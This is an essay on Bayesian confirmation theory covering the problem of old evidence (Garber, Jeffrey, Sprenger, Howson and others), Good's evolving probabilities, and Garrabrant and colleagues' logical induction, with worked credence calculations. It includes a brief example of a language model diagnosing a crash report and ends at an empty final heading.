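Ellery Eells separated several problems that are easy to confuse. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, sets them out according to when the fact and the theory arrived:

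- **Old new evidence.** The fact came to light after the theory, as the bending of starlight did, but everyone has since absorbed it.
- **Old old evidence.** The fact came before the theory, and everyone has since absorbed both the fact and its connection with the theory. Mercury's orbit is in this position today.
- **New old evidence.** The fact came before the theory, and somebody is only now discovering that the theory accounts for it. Mercury's orbit was in this position in 1915.

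New old evidence raises the dynamic question of why confidence in the theory should go up at that moment. Old new evidence and old old evidence raise the static question of why, for example, Mercury's orbit still counts in favour of general relativity when mentioning it no longer changes anyone's confidence in the theory.

A natural answer to the static question is that learning E would have raised one's credence in T if one hadn't already known E. Even if this is right, it can't settle the dynamic question, because Einstein's confidence actually rose even though he already knew about Mercury.

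### Garber's pocket calculator

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), proposed that what Einstein learned in 1915 was that general relativity entails the already known advance of Mercury's perihelion. A logically omniscient physicist could never learn this, because his initial credence in the theory would already take Mercury into account. Bayesians had accepted omniscience as an idealization that mattered only for mathematics, but if Garber is right, it also undermines their account of how people learn about the world. Garber also found it absurd to call someone irrational for not knowing the smallest prime above a million, when nobody would call them irrational for not knowing the number of volumes in the Library of Congress.

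Garber's remedy was to shrink the language. Some Bayesians imagine a scientific robot whose language can express anything science might ever need. Such a robot considers only logically consistent possibilities, so it has to be logically omniscient. Garber preferred to think of Bayesian theory as a pocket calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to her current problem. For Mercury, these are T, E, and the sentence "T entails E", or R for short. The calculator treats each as a single unit with no inner structure, so all eight ways of marking the three true or false count as possibilities. The axioms require certainty only about combinations such as "R or not R", so her credence in R can be anything from 0 to 1.

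So far nothing connects R with entailment. Garber therefore added a rule based on modus ponens, the step from "A" and "A entails B" to "B":

Cr(T and R) = Cr(T and E and R).

In other words, she gives no credence to the possibility that T is true and entails E while E is false.

He then proved that the rule doesn't bring omniscience back. Even in a language with infinitely many basic sentences, some set of credences obeys both the axioms and the rule and leaves nearly every entailment sentence strictly between 0 and 1. He also proved that learning R can raise the credence in T when E is already certain. In his example, T and R each start at 0.4 and E at 1:

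| | R true | R false |
|---|---|---|
| **T true** | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **T false** | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Learning R eliminates the right-hand column, and the credence in T becomes 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. The update is ordinary conditionalization, so the physicist learns about logic by the same rule as she learns about planets. (Garber preferred this to letting credences evolve without conditionalization, an approach on which, as he stated it, her credence in T need not move at all if E is already certain.)

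The modus ponens rule is too weak to give R its meaning. Garber admitted in a note that the rule would hold equally well if R meant just "T and E". We could add further rules, but each one reduces what the scientist is allowed not to know. One tempting rule, that anyone certain of "if T then E" must be certain of R, would defeat the solution. Anyone certain of E is certain of "if T then E" for every T, even a false or irrelevant one, so a scientist certain of Mercury's orbit would have to conclude that every theory entails it. R therefore has to get its meaning from outside the calculator, from what the scientist meant when she typed it in.

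Eells also found it odd that the calculator can require certainty about "if U then V" while allowing doubt about whether H entails E. It requires certainty because the form of "if U then V" makes it a tautology, but H and E have exactly the same forms as U and V. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, calls this "selective blindness". The description is fair, but real people are selectively blind too, as when a student recognises a tautology in one exercise and misses it in the next. Garber is not describing an ideal reasoner, so the oddity matters less.

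### Why a possible rise is not enough

Garber's result for old evidence is an existence theorem, which means that learning R raises the credence in T for some initial credences. For others, learning R lowers it, and the rules allow both. Suppose T and R are independent and each has credence 0.4, so that the four cells of the table are 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.36. Adding 0.14 to each cell where T and R agree and subtracting it from each cell where they differ gives the table above. Moving 0.1 the other way from the same starting point gives 0.06, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.26. Learning R then lowers the physicist's credence in T from 0.4 to 0.15.

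The difference lies in one comparison. Learning R raises the credence in T exactly when

Cr(R given T) > Cr(R given not-T),

that is, when she thinks the theory likelier to entail the fact if the theory is true than if it is false. In the first table the two figures are 0.75 and about 0.17. This is the likelihood ratio again, with an entailment in place of an observation. But when is it reasonable to think so? For a hypothesis in biology and Kepler's laws, there seems to be no reason at all. Garber said that he couldn't find any illuminating description of the circumstances in which one should.

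Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, published in the same volume, offers one. His example is Newton, who could expect a true theory of gravitation to explain the tides before he knew the detailed facts about them. Let B be the claim that the theory bears on the tides, meaning that it entails some definite answer about how they behave. Let G be the claim that it gets them right, meaning that it entails the true answer. A true theory can't entail anything false, so if T is true and bears on the tides, it gets them right:

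Cr(T and G) = Cr(T and B).

Now make two assumptions. Newton isn't already sure that his theory entails nothing false about the tides, so Cr(B) is greater than Cr(G). And learning merely that the theory bears on the tides wouldn't make him more doubtful of it, so Cr(T and B) is at least Cr(T) × Cr(B). Dividing by Cr(G) gives

Cr(T given G) ≥ Cr(T) × Cr(B) / Cr(G),

and the last fraction is greater than 1. If he thinks it 60% likely that the theory bears on the tides and 40% likely that it gets them right, then finding that it does get them right multiplies his credence in the theory by at least 1.5.

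This improves on an existence proof because we now know what to ask about a particular scientist. Jeffrey also gives a good example of the assumption failing. If a theory of acupuncture turned out to entail the correct value of the gravitational red shift, we would naturally suspect that the theory contradicts itself and therefore entails everything.

John Earman objected that the assumption has an odd consequence. Suppose a physicist has no idea how the calculation will turn out and gives equal credence to "T entails E" and "T entails not-E". Then Cr(B) is twice Cr(G), and learning that T entails E must at least double her credence in T. Her credence can't double if it began above 0.5, so Jeffrey's condition can't hold for her if she already thought T more likely than not. Sprenger thinks this severely limits the solution.

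The objection is weaker than it looks. If someone knows E and gives T a credence of 0.8, and learning that T bears on E leaves that credence unchanged, she must also think it at least 80% likely that T, if it bears on E at all, entails E. Someone confident in T should expect T to agree with what she knows. If she instead thought T equally likely to entail E or its negation, she would be giving a theory she believes a 50% chance of being refuted by a fact she knows.

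Sprenger's other objection is harder to answer. He accepts that a theory that implies something definite about the tides is a better theory to work on, but denies that this makes it more likely to be true. Karl Popper had argued that it makes the theory less likely, since a theory with more content can be wrong in more ways. Jeffrey needs only the assumption that learning B doesn't lower the credence in T, but Popper's point is a reason to think it sometimes should.

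We could avoid the dispute by making the stronger assumption that Newton was certain from the start that his theory entails some answer about the tides. Learning B then couldn't lower his confidence in the theory. Earman replied that real scientists are rarely in this position. Even Einstein wasn't certain what his theory entailed when he announced his result on Mercury. He noted in his paper that he had no proof that his solution of the equations was the only one meeting the relevant conditions.

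### Bringing in the rival theory

How much an explanation is worth also depends on whether other theories could have supplied one. Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, compare T with its nearest competitor. Their conditions concern the credence in T in four situations:

- It is higher if only T adequately explains E than if neither theory does.
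- It is higher if only T explains E than if only the competitor does.
- It is higher if both explain E than if only the competitor does.
- It is at least as high if both explain E as if neither does.

Suppose a physicist's credence in T would be 0.8 if only T explained the orbit, 0.5 if both theories or neither did, and 0.2 if only the competitor did. She then learns that T explains it but remains unsure about the competitor, so her new credence is a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.5. If she had learned that T doesn't explain it, her credence would have been a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.2. So the discovery raises her confidence whatever the weights, as long as she is unsure about the competitor. This doesn't require E to be certain or the explanation to be a strict deduction.

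Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, give competing theories an even larger role. They propose that known evidence confirms a theory when people become more confident that only that theory accounts for it. This seems right about much scientific argument. A physicist who has long known that T explains E may still become more confident in T after working out that a promising alternative doesn't explain E.

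The wider notion of explanation has a drawback, which Kinney (2017) illustrates with a medical example in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*. Kinney asks whether a doctor who knows that her patient has lung cancer should become more confident that the patient smokes when she learns that smoking explains lung cancer. He argues that if she already has the statistics on smokers and cancer, they determine how confident she should be, and learning that smoking explains cancer adds nothing. If the statistics are new to her, they are new evidence, and there is no problem of old evidence to solve.

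The remaining cases lack statistics. In one, two materials are stored side by side for the only time in history, and the warehouse burns down. Chemists later devise a theory that such materials probably ignite when stored together. Kinney grants that the fire seems to support the theory, but sees no independent reason to accept Hartmann and Fitelson's conditions here. Accepting them would mean assuming that a true theory is more likely to explain events like the fire, and there are no other such events on which to base that assumption.

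The warehouse is a fair challenge, but the argument about the doctor assumes too much, because she can have the statistics without having worked out what they imply. A doctor with ten thousand records may not have noticed that most of the cancers are in smokers, and finding this out can reasonably change her opinion about her patient, even though she already had every record. An explanation has nothing to add to Kinney's statistics only if she has already analysed them. People often haven't done that analysis, which was the reason for giving up the assumption of omniscience.

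### Sprenger's theorem

Sprenger imagines a scientist who understands the theories and what they mean for observation, but who reasons imperfectly and doesn't know the observational record. Reviewers of scientific papers do something similar when they ask how probable a result would be if the theory were true and if it were false. The imagined scientist isn't certain of E, so the relevant credences needn't all be 1. The theorem has three conditions, where R again stands for "T entails E".

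The first is that Cr(E given T and R) = 1, which again follows by modus ponens. The second is that if T is false, whether T entails E makes no difference to the credence in E. In Sprenger's example, a man whose employer has refused him leave for a skiing trip says that if he were going, he would buy a new winter jacket. Anyone who already knows the trip is off learns nothing from this about whether he will buy one.

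The third condition puts a ceiling on how probable E is when T is true but doesn't entail it:

Cr(E given T and not-R) < (odds on R given T) / (odds on R given not-T).

If all three hold, then Cr(T given E and R) is greater than Cr(T given E).

In an illustrative case, a physicist has a credence of 0.3 in T. She thinks R is 50% likely if T is true and 40% likely if T is false. She thinks E is certain if T is true and entails it, 30% likely if T is true but doesn't entail it, and 20% likely if T is false, whether or not R holds. The ceiling is then 1 / (0.4/0.6), or 1.5. No probability exceeds 1, so the third condition holds easily.

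Before she discovers R, the two ways for E to be true have credences

Cr(T and E) = 0.3 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.195
Cr(not-T and E) = 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14,

so Cr(T given E) = 0.195 / 0.335, or about 0.58. After she discovers R,

Cr(T and E and R) = 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15
Cr(not-T and E and R) = 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.056,

so Cr(T given E and R) = 0.15 / 0.206, or about 0.73. Had she found instead that T doesn't entail E, her credence would have dropped to about 0.35. The calculation was a real test, and it could have gone against the theory.

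Much of the rise in her confidence comes from learning that E, which she already knew, is stronger evidence for T than she had realised. R by itself would take her only from 0.3 to about 0.35, because she thought R nearly as likely if T was false as if it was true. But R also raises the likelihood ratio of E. Before the discovery, E was 65% likely if T was true and 20% likely if it was false, a ratio of 3.25. Afterwards, E is certain if T is true, so the ratio is 1 / 0.2, or 5.

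The third condition deserves more suspicion than it has had. Given the other two, it is equivalent to the conclusion, as one can check by running the algebra backwards. Sprenger complains that one of Earman's alternative conditions nearly assumes what it should prove, but his own condition is at least as close to the conclusion in logical strength. Its advantage is that people can judge it more easily.

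The condition can fail. Suppose the physicist thinks R is only 20% likely if T is true and still 40% likely if T is false. Perhaps she suspects, as with the acupuncture theory, that T entails so much only because it is inconsistent. The ceiling on the probability of E when T is true but doesn't entail E then falls to 0.375. If she puts that probability at 50%, the condition fails, and discovering R lowers her credence in T from about 0.56 to 0.52.

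Sprenger's second theorem requires only that E be nearly certain given T and R, so that it covers looser explanations and proofs so complicated that scientists doubt them. Kinney accepts the theorem for strict entailment but not for looser explanation. In the looser case, the theorem's third condition may depend on true theories being more likely than false ones to explain things, but false theories often explain things very well. For example, Harold Hotelling's economic model treats consumers as if they lived along a line, yet it makes the clustering of electronics shops around one London street less surprising.

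The dynamic question was why Einstein's actual confidence rose, but these credences belong to an imagined scientist. Suppose, though, that a real physicist has the credences that the imagined scientist would have after learning E. Then her credence in E is 1, and her credence in T rises from 0.58 to 0.73 when she finishes the calculation. In that case, Garber's model and Sprenger's describe the same event, and the imagined scientist helps explain where the numbers in Garber's table might come from.

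Elga and Rayo's idea that a person has several sets of credences suggests another way to handle some of these cases. A physicist might be certain of Mercury's orbit when asked about planets, yet not have it in mind when she assesses a theory of gravity. If she then recalls the orbit while assessing the theory, E is new information for the credences she was using to judge it. This account would fit someone who had overlooked Mercury. It fits Einstein less well, because he needed to do a calculation rather than be reminded of the orbit.

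### Theories built to fit

Not every theory gains by accounting for a known fact. If a theorist designs T to entail E, she knows R from the beginning. Then Cr(R given E) = 1, and conditionalizing on something certain changes nothing:

Cr(T given E and R) = Cr(T given E).

Jeffrey describes the crudest way to construct a theory that entails a known fact E, which is to combine E with whatever hypothesis G one wants to support. "Mercury's perihelion advances as observed, and the stars govern our fates" entails the fact about Mercury, but that is no reason to think better of astrology. General relativity was different because Einstein hadn't used Mercury's orbit to construct it.

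The builder's credence needn't be low, though. In the example above, a physicist with the same credences who had known R all along would have started at 0.73. But she can't count the fit twice, once when she decides how plausible her theory is and again when she announces that it fits.

If something in a language model functions as a credence, the distinction also applies to a common use of such models. Suppose a programmer pastes in a crash report and asks for the cause. The whole report is in the prompt, so all of it is old evidence for the model. The model conjectures that two processes are writing to the same file. It then works through the code and finds that this would also produce a strange timestamp in the log, which it had not used to form the conjecture. It has learned an R. If it had assigned a higher probability to the conjecture having this consequence if true than if false,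 its confidence in the conjecture should rise, even though nothing has entered the conversation since the question.

If the model arrived at the conjecture by looking for something that would produce the timestamp, finding that the conjecture explains the timestamp adds no support. A programmer who reads only the answer, "two processes are writing to the file, which explains the timestamp", can't tell whether the model worked this way. The order of steps in the chain of thought gives some indication, but it isn't reliable even if the chain is accurate. The model had the whole report when it wrote the conjecture, so the timestamp may have influenced the conjecture before the model mentioned it. The programmer would do better to withhold one line of the log and check afterwards whether the diagnosis explains it.

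### Why Mercury still counts

The static question concerns physicists who have long known both the theory and its connection with Mercury. Eells suggested that E is evidence for T if E confirmed T at some time in the past. But on Garber's account, the discovery of R confirmed T, and E never did. A fact about the past also can't explain why people later change their view of how strong the evidence is.

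David Christensen proposed a different measure of support, the credence in T if E is true minus the credence in T if E is false. Suppose Cr(E) is 0.999, Cr(T) is 0.3, and T entails E. Learning E raises the credence in T by only about 0.0003. But because T entails E, the credence in T if E is false is 0, so the support on Christensen's measure is about 0.3. The measure works well for facts that are almost certain. When Cr(E) is exactly 1, however, calculating the credence in T given not-E requires dividing by zero, so the measure has no clear value.

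In the 1980s and 1990s Colin Howson developed the answer that most people think of first, which is to remove E from what the scientist knows and ask how much learning E would then change her odds on T. This works for some cases. Someone who has already seen a coin land heads in eight of ten tosses can still ask how strongly that result supports the hypothesis that the coin lands heads 80% of the time over the hypothesis that it is fair. The result has a probability of about 0.30 on the first hypothesis and 0.044 on the second, so the likelihood ratio is nearly 7, even though the person already knows the result.

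Charles Chihara objected that one can't usually remove a single belief on its own. An astronomer who tries to set aside E, the advance of Mercury's perihelion, still knows the recorded positions of the planet, and the advance follows from them. If she believes everything that follows from her other beliefs, she will still believe E. She could set aside the records as well, but then she must decide what to do about the textbooks, and about the theories that people accepted because of the records. Her answer about how strongly E supports T may depend on these choices.

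Going back to an actual time before she knew E is no better. If her confidence in E grew gradually, there may have been no such time, and without E, T might not have occurred to anyone. Sprenger concludes that Howson's proposal often fails to determine whether the support is strong, weak or nil. Sprenger's own imagined scientist is less tied to any particular person's history, but he admits that he hasn't given a full theory of this sort of reasoning.

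Howson eventually gave up the counterfactual answer, and with it the view that probabilities in science are personal degrees of belief. *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson*, a blog post, reports that he confirmed this when asked. He argues that if a credence reports what someone believes now, she can't give E less than 1 while knowing it. He moved to an objective theory, in which a probability is a relation between a claim and a stated body of information, regardless of what anyone believes. One can then leave Mercury out of the stated information without pretending not to know about it.

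On this theory the calculation for Mercury is short. General relativity predicts 43 seconds of arc and the observed figure is 45, give or take 5, so the observation has a probability of about 1 if general relativity is true. The only serious alternative at the time was the classical theory, which made such an observation extremely improbable. If its probability on the classical theory was 1 in 10,000, the likelihood ratio is 10,000, and even someone who gave general relativity a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 should raise that to about 0.91.

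A theory that explains a known fact can still be improbable if its prior probability is low. Howson imagines a fair-looking coin tossed 100 times, and a hypothesis that combines the exact number of heads observed with the claim that the moon is mostly green cheese. This hypothesis predicts the number of heads perfectly, while the hypothesis that the coin is fair gives that exact number a low probability. Nobody should believe the green-cheese hypothesis, because its prior probability is zero or close to zero.

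Howson uses this calculation against Garber. Einstein and nearly every physicist since have said that Mercury's motion confirmed general relativity. Garber's view implies that they were mistaken and that a fact of logic confirmed it instead. Since entailment between sentences can be encoded as a claim about numbers, this would mean that arithmetic confirmed a theory of gravity, which Howson finds bizarre. He agrees that discovering the entailment raised people's confidence in general relativity, but a drug could also do that without being evidence for the theory.

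The comparison with the drug is unfair, because a drug would have raised Einstein's confidence whether or not the theory accounted for Mercury, while the calculation raised it only because of its result. The complaint about Mercury is stronger, but it counts more against Garber's description of the case than against his model. In the worked example, the orbit supports the theory both before and after the discovery, and the discovery raises the orbit's likelihood ratio from 3.25 to 5. One can say that the orbit is the evidence and that the entailment shows how strong that evidence is.

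Glymour's objection was more radical. He thought Garber's solution was in a sense correct, but said that if what matters is a structural connection between theory and evidence, philosophers should study that connection, and degrees of belief are "at best, epiphenomenal". Garber replied that such connections are too easy to find. On Glymour's own account, evidence supports a hypothesis with the help of auxiliary assumptions, and a suitably contrived assumption can connect sociological survey figures with an equation in physics. Something has to determine which connections should change anyone's mind, and prior credences can do that.

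Howson's objective theory is a better answer to the static question than any of its rivals here, at least where the competing scientific theories give definite probabilities to the evidence. It is not an answer to the dynamic question, because its probabilities belong to an ideal reasoner who already knows what follows from general relativity. Howson accepts that such a reasoner can't gain confidence by learning a theorem. His theory resembles the view that Bob's evidence about the tree supported the right answer all along. That may be true, but a physicist can't use it to decide how confident to be before she finishes her calculation.

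A physicist can use Garber's model to work out her new credence in a theory T when she learns that it entails a known fact E, provided that she already has a credence in "T entails E" and a credence in T given that entailment. A physicist who had never thought of applying the theory to Mercury would have had neither.

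## Credences that change while a computation runs

Conditionalizing on a discovery requires an earlier credence in it, and people working on a hard problem often have none. Suppose a chess player is 70% confident that White can force a win. After ten minutes of analysis she notices a quiet knight move for Black, and her confidence falls to 40%. She had never considered the move, so she had no earlier credence in "Black can defend with the knight" and could not have reached 40% by conditionalizing on it.

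I. J. Good used the terms "dynamic probability" and "evolving probability" for a credence that changes as computation proceeds, without the reasoner conditionalizing on a new proposition. The central case in his essay *Dynamic probability, computer chess, and the measurement of knowledge* (1977) is chess, which is a suitable example because both players can see the whole board and the rules already determine whether White can force a win from it. A logically omniscient player would therefore have a credence of 1 or 0 that White can force a win. Real players and programs can't examine enough lines of play to find out, so they have to stop at some point and estimate.

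Suppose a chess program playing White is choosing between a bishop move and a rook move. It assigns a probability of 0.6 that the bishop move leads to a forced win and 0.5 that the rook move does. Then it searches one move deeper. Black has two replies to the bishop move, and the program puts the probability that White can force a win at 0.7 after one and 0.2 after the other. The bishop move leads to a forced win only if White can force a win against both replies, so its probability can't be higher than 0.2, and the program should now play the rook move.

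We could describe this as conditionalization, but the program would then need a prior credence for every result that the deeper search might produce. Storing and updating them would take far more work than the search. Good's approach needs only the current estimates, which a program can also use to decide where to search next. An estimate made in the middle of an exchange of pieces is likely to change a lot with further analysis, while an estimate for a quiet position probably won't, so the program should spend more time on the exchange.

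What this doesn't explain is why the chess player should have ended up at 40% and not at 10%.

### Garber's objections

Garber considered evolving credences before he settled on his own model, in which the physicist conditionalizes on the entailment. Under the evolving-credence rule, someone who learns that H entails E must raise Cr(E given H) to 1, and then adjust her other credences until they obey the probability axioms, or come as close as her knowledge of logic allows. Obeying the axioms becomes a goal she works towards, and the theorems of probability apply to her fully only when she has reached it. Garber found this unattractive but thought Bayesians could learn to accept it, and he rejected the rule for three other reasons.

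Coherence doesn't determine what credences should become after a logical discovery. Suppose a physicist's credence is 0.3 in H and 0.2 in "H and E". Once she learns that H entails E, the two must be equal. She can lower H to 0.2, raise "H and E" to 0.3, or move both to 0.5. All of these are coherent, so coherence alone doesn't determine whether the discovery counts for H or against it.

It also treats logic and observation differently, since the reasoner conditionalizes when she learns a fact about the world but not when she learns a fact about logic. Garber wanted to remove this kind of asymmetry. The reasoner could avoid it by giving up conditionalization altogether. When she observed something, she would become certain of it and then adjust her other credences until they were coherent again. But then nothing would determine how much the bending of starlight should raise her confidence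 in general relativity, and the account would be vague about ordinary science too.

Garber thought the most serious objection was the one about old evidence. Einstein was already certain of Mercury's orbit, so Cr(E given T) was already 1. Under the rule, he had nothing to adjust when he found that the theory entailed the orbit, and his confidence in the theory should have stayed the same.

All three are fair objections to the rule as he stated it. But that rule fixes only one number and doesn't constrain the others, so the objections may show only that evolving credences need a better rule, one that specifies what makes some changes reasonable and others not.

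### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a standard of this kind. They object that Hacking's approach relaxes the rules until the reasoner has proved an implication, but leaves open what her credences should be before then. A bettor with a baseless credence of 0.98 in one answer breaks none of Hacking's axioms. In their proposal, logical induction, they judge credences by whether anyone could get rich by betting against them.

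We can model a reasoner's credences as prices in a market that opens once a day and trades in sentences of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices and has to buy or sell at them, so a price of 75 cents expresses a credence of 0.75. Meanwhile, a slow proof process publishes theorems. In the standard example, by day n it has published every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters from the usual axioms of arithmetic.

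The traders are computer programs. Each day a trader places an order, such as "buy three shares in this sentence and sell two in that one", which can depend on today's prices and all earlier prices. Traders must be efficient, meaning that the time they take to work out the order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Their orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

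On any day, many sentences are still unsettled, so a trader's holdings have no single value. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every way of labelling the sentences true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Each labelling gives the trader a possible net worth. A trader exploits the market if its possible net worths, across all days and labellings, never drop below some fixed floor but have no upper limit.

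For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on every share is certainly worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B separately. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, paying $5. After the proof of "A or B" appears, every remaining labelling makes at least one of the two true, so the holdings are worth at least $10. The reasoner's credences in A and B were too low in total.

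The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of daily prices that meets it. The criterion is a weaker form of the Dutch book test. Hacking excused the bettor from losses she couldn't have foreseen given what she knew. Under this criterion, the reasoner may lose money to someone who happens to know a digit of π, and she fails only if some quickly computable strategy could win an unlimited amount from her while risking a limited amount.

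### How the algorithm sets its prices

It isn't obvious that any prices can meet the criterion, because the trades depend on the prices and the prices must be set to account for the trades. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, a trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at any other price would profit at every price. The continuity requirement removes this difficulty, because a trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must do neither at some price in between.

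The algorithm finds such prices by adding each order to the price and keeping the result between 0 and 1. Suppose a trader orders 0.6 − p shares of a sentence when the price is p, where a negative number means a sale. The adjusted price is p + (0.6 − p), or 0.6, and at 0.6 the trader orders nothing. If another trader orders one share whatever the price, the adjustment pushes the price up to $1. The trader can then buy its share, because it pays $1 for something that can't be worth more.

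With many sentences, the adjustment moves all the prices together. Because the adjustment is continuous and every price lies between 0 and 1, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it can't make a profit. The exact list may include numbers that a computer can't write down, so the algorithm searches for a list of fractions close enough to keep the trader's profit on day n to at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. The trader's total profit over all time then can't exceed $1.

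To deal with all traders rather than just one, the algorithm combines them into a single firm. It adds one trader a day from a list of every efficient trader and gives each one budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It shrinks any order that could take a trader over its budget, and weights trader number k with budget b by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ in the firm's total order. With these weights, the firm's combined losses can never exceed $2, so if any one trader could make unlimited profits, the firm would too. But the algorithm sets prices so that the firm never makes more than $1, which means no efficient trader can exploit the market.

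### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm only to be computable and to keep the traders from getting rich. They derive each of its other properties from the criterion, usually by describing a trader that would get rich if that property did not hold.

The price of each sentence converges. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the axioms of probability, so every theorem ends up at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0. This is the logical omniscience of the standard theory, but it is reached only in the limit of infinite computation.

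A logical inductor can learn a pattern among theorems before their proofs arrive. A simple program that starts every sentence at 0 and changes it to 1 on finding a proof can't do this, though it also gets the theorems right in the end. If a program can quickly write down a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the theorems are extremely hard to prove. For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this in general. One can still prove it for each input by running the program, which might take a million days for the hundredth input. A logical inductor eventually becomes confident about each new input long before anyone could finish the run. If it didn't, a trader could keep buying the cheap shares, wait for each run to finish and collect $1 per share. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician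 G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

The prices also come to reflect logical relationships between unsettled sentences. Suppose that for each input, exactly one of the sentences "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" is true. Then the sum of the three prices for input n on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even while nobody knows which sentence is true.

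Logical inductors are calibrated only in a limited sense. Suppose the axioms prove or disprove every sentence on a list, and a logical inductor prices sentences on that list at about 80 cents infinitely often. The share of true sentences among those priced at about 80 cents then comes close to 80% again and again, and if it converges, it converges to 80%.

The exception is necessary because good credences can look badly calibrated for long periods. For example, sentences might come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on. Each batch is assigned a different remote digit of π, and all its sentences are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't work out the digits should give every sentence a credence of 0.5. But if the batch of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the next batch is false, the figure drops to 10% or less.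 The proportion may keep swinging like this forever.

Calibration is also easy to fake. A forecaster can improve a poor record on her 80% predictions by assigning 80% to a few claims she is sure of. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove the stronger result that the prices show no lasting bias on sentences chosen by any efficient method. If the share of truths among the chosen sentences converges, the average price approaches the same value. If it doesn't converge, the average error still shrinks to zero as long as an efficient program can find out how each chosen prediction turned out before the next one is due.

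A logical inductor also has credences about its own later credences. Its prices are the output of a program, so a claim such as "the price of this sentence on day 1,000 will be above 70 cents" is a sentence of arithmetic and has its own price. In the long run, a sentence's current price approaches the inductor's expected value for its price on a chosen later day, a version of the martingale condition. If the inductor assigns equal probability to prices of 90 cents and 30 cents tomorrow, today's price should be close to 60 cents.

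A related theorem shows that a logical inductor's present credences defer to its later ones, which rest on more computation. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later give a sentence a probability above 95%, it now gives that sentence a probability of at least 95%, even if its present credence is low. The exact theorem blurs the 95% threshold slightly to allow for sentences that refer to their own future probability. For example, if a sentence is true only when its later probability is below 50%, then learning that the later probability will be 50% or more is a reason to reject it.

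### Betting on remote digits of π

The bettor on π needs credences for a digit she can't yet calculate. To apply the theory, we have to replace her single digit with an endless list of digits. Let the sentence for day n state that a particular digit of π is a 7, and let the positions of these digits grow so fast that the calculation is always far too long to finish on the day.

Suppose also that the digits look random to anyone with limited time. More precisely, suppose that one tenth of the sentences are true in any endless series that an efficient method chooses from the list, even if the method uses the market's prices. Logical induction does not establish this assumption about π. If the assumption holds, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents.

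To see why, suppose the price was 15 cents or more on infinitely many of these days. A trader could sell a share on each of them. About one in ten of the sentences would turn out true and cost the trader $1. It would therefore receive at least 15 cents a share and pay out 10 cents on average, which would put it about $50 ahead after a thousand shares. It would need to sell a few shares at a time and wait for proofs of those digits before selling more, because until then every sentence it has sold might be true. If the price repeatedly fell to 5 cents, a similar trader could profit by buying.

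The price of each sentence eventually moves away from 10 cents for good, because the proof process will establish whether the digit is a 7. The credence of 0.1 is therefore a reasonable stage on the way to 0 or 1. Under the standard theory, 0.1 is a mistake from the start. Hacking's theory permits it, but also permits 0.98. Of the three, only logical induction supports 0.1 over the alternatives, based on a long record of similar digits.

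### How much of Garber's case survives

Given a proof process and a list of traders, the algorithm produces a definite price for every sentence every day, which partly answers the complaint that evolving credences are indeterminate. Many different sequences of prices satisfy the criterion alone, but it does rule out any policy that keeps ignoring a pattern an efficient trader could exploit, whereas Garber's rule had nothing comparable.

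The asymmetry between logic and observation largely disappears as well. Garrabrant and colleagues define conditional prices by the usual ratio, and prove that conditionalizing a logical inductor on an extra sentence yields another logical inductor, for the original axioms plus that sentence. The extra sentence can report an observation, so the reasoner can conditionalize on what she observes and go on calculating, and her credences satisfy the same criterion throughout.

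Early on, such ratios can exceed 1. If the inductor hasn't yet learned how "and" works for a particular pair of sentences, it might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent. The conditional price of A given B would then be $12, so the definition caps it at $1.

Logical induction does less to answer the old-evidence objection than it does the others. Garber's argument depended on a rule that requires only that Cr(E given T) be 1. In the market, the price of T can move for many reasons while E stays at $1, so it no longer follows that Einstein's confidence in T had to stay the same. But the theorems don't show that it should have risen. Garrabrant and colleagues list the proper use of old evidence among what they want from a good reasoner, and describe their algorithm's performance on it as "interesting but unclear".

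A rise might come about if theories that unexpectedly explained known facts had usually done well afterwards. A trader that bought shares in such theories would have prospered, and its purchases would push up the price of the next one. This would give an empirical reason for the assumption Jeffrey and Sprenger needed, that true theories are more likely than false ones to account for what we know. It wouldn't help with Kinney's burnt warehouse, where there are no similar cases to learn from. There are also no proofs of physical theories to settle the shares, so the trader might wait a very long time to be paid.

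Evolving credences also let a reasoner recover after wrongly ruling out an answer, an advantage that Garber didn't discuss. Conditionalization can't raise a probability from zero, but a logical inductor can assign a sentence probability zero one day and raise it later. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, the inductor's probability for it eventually settles strictly between 0 and 1.

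### No guarantee for any particular day

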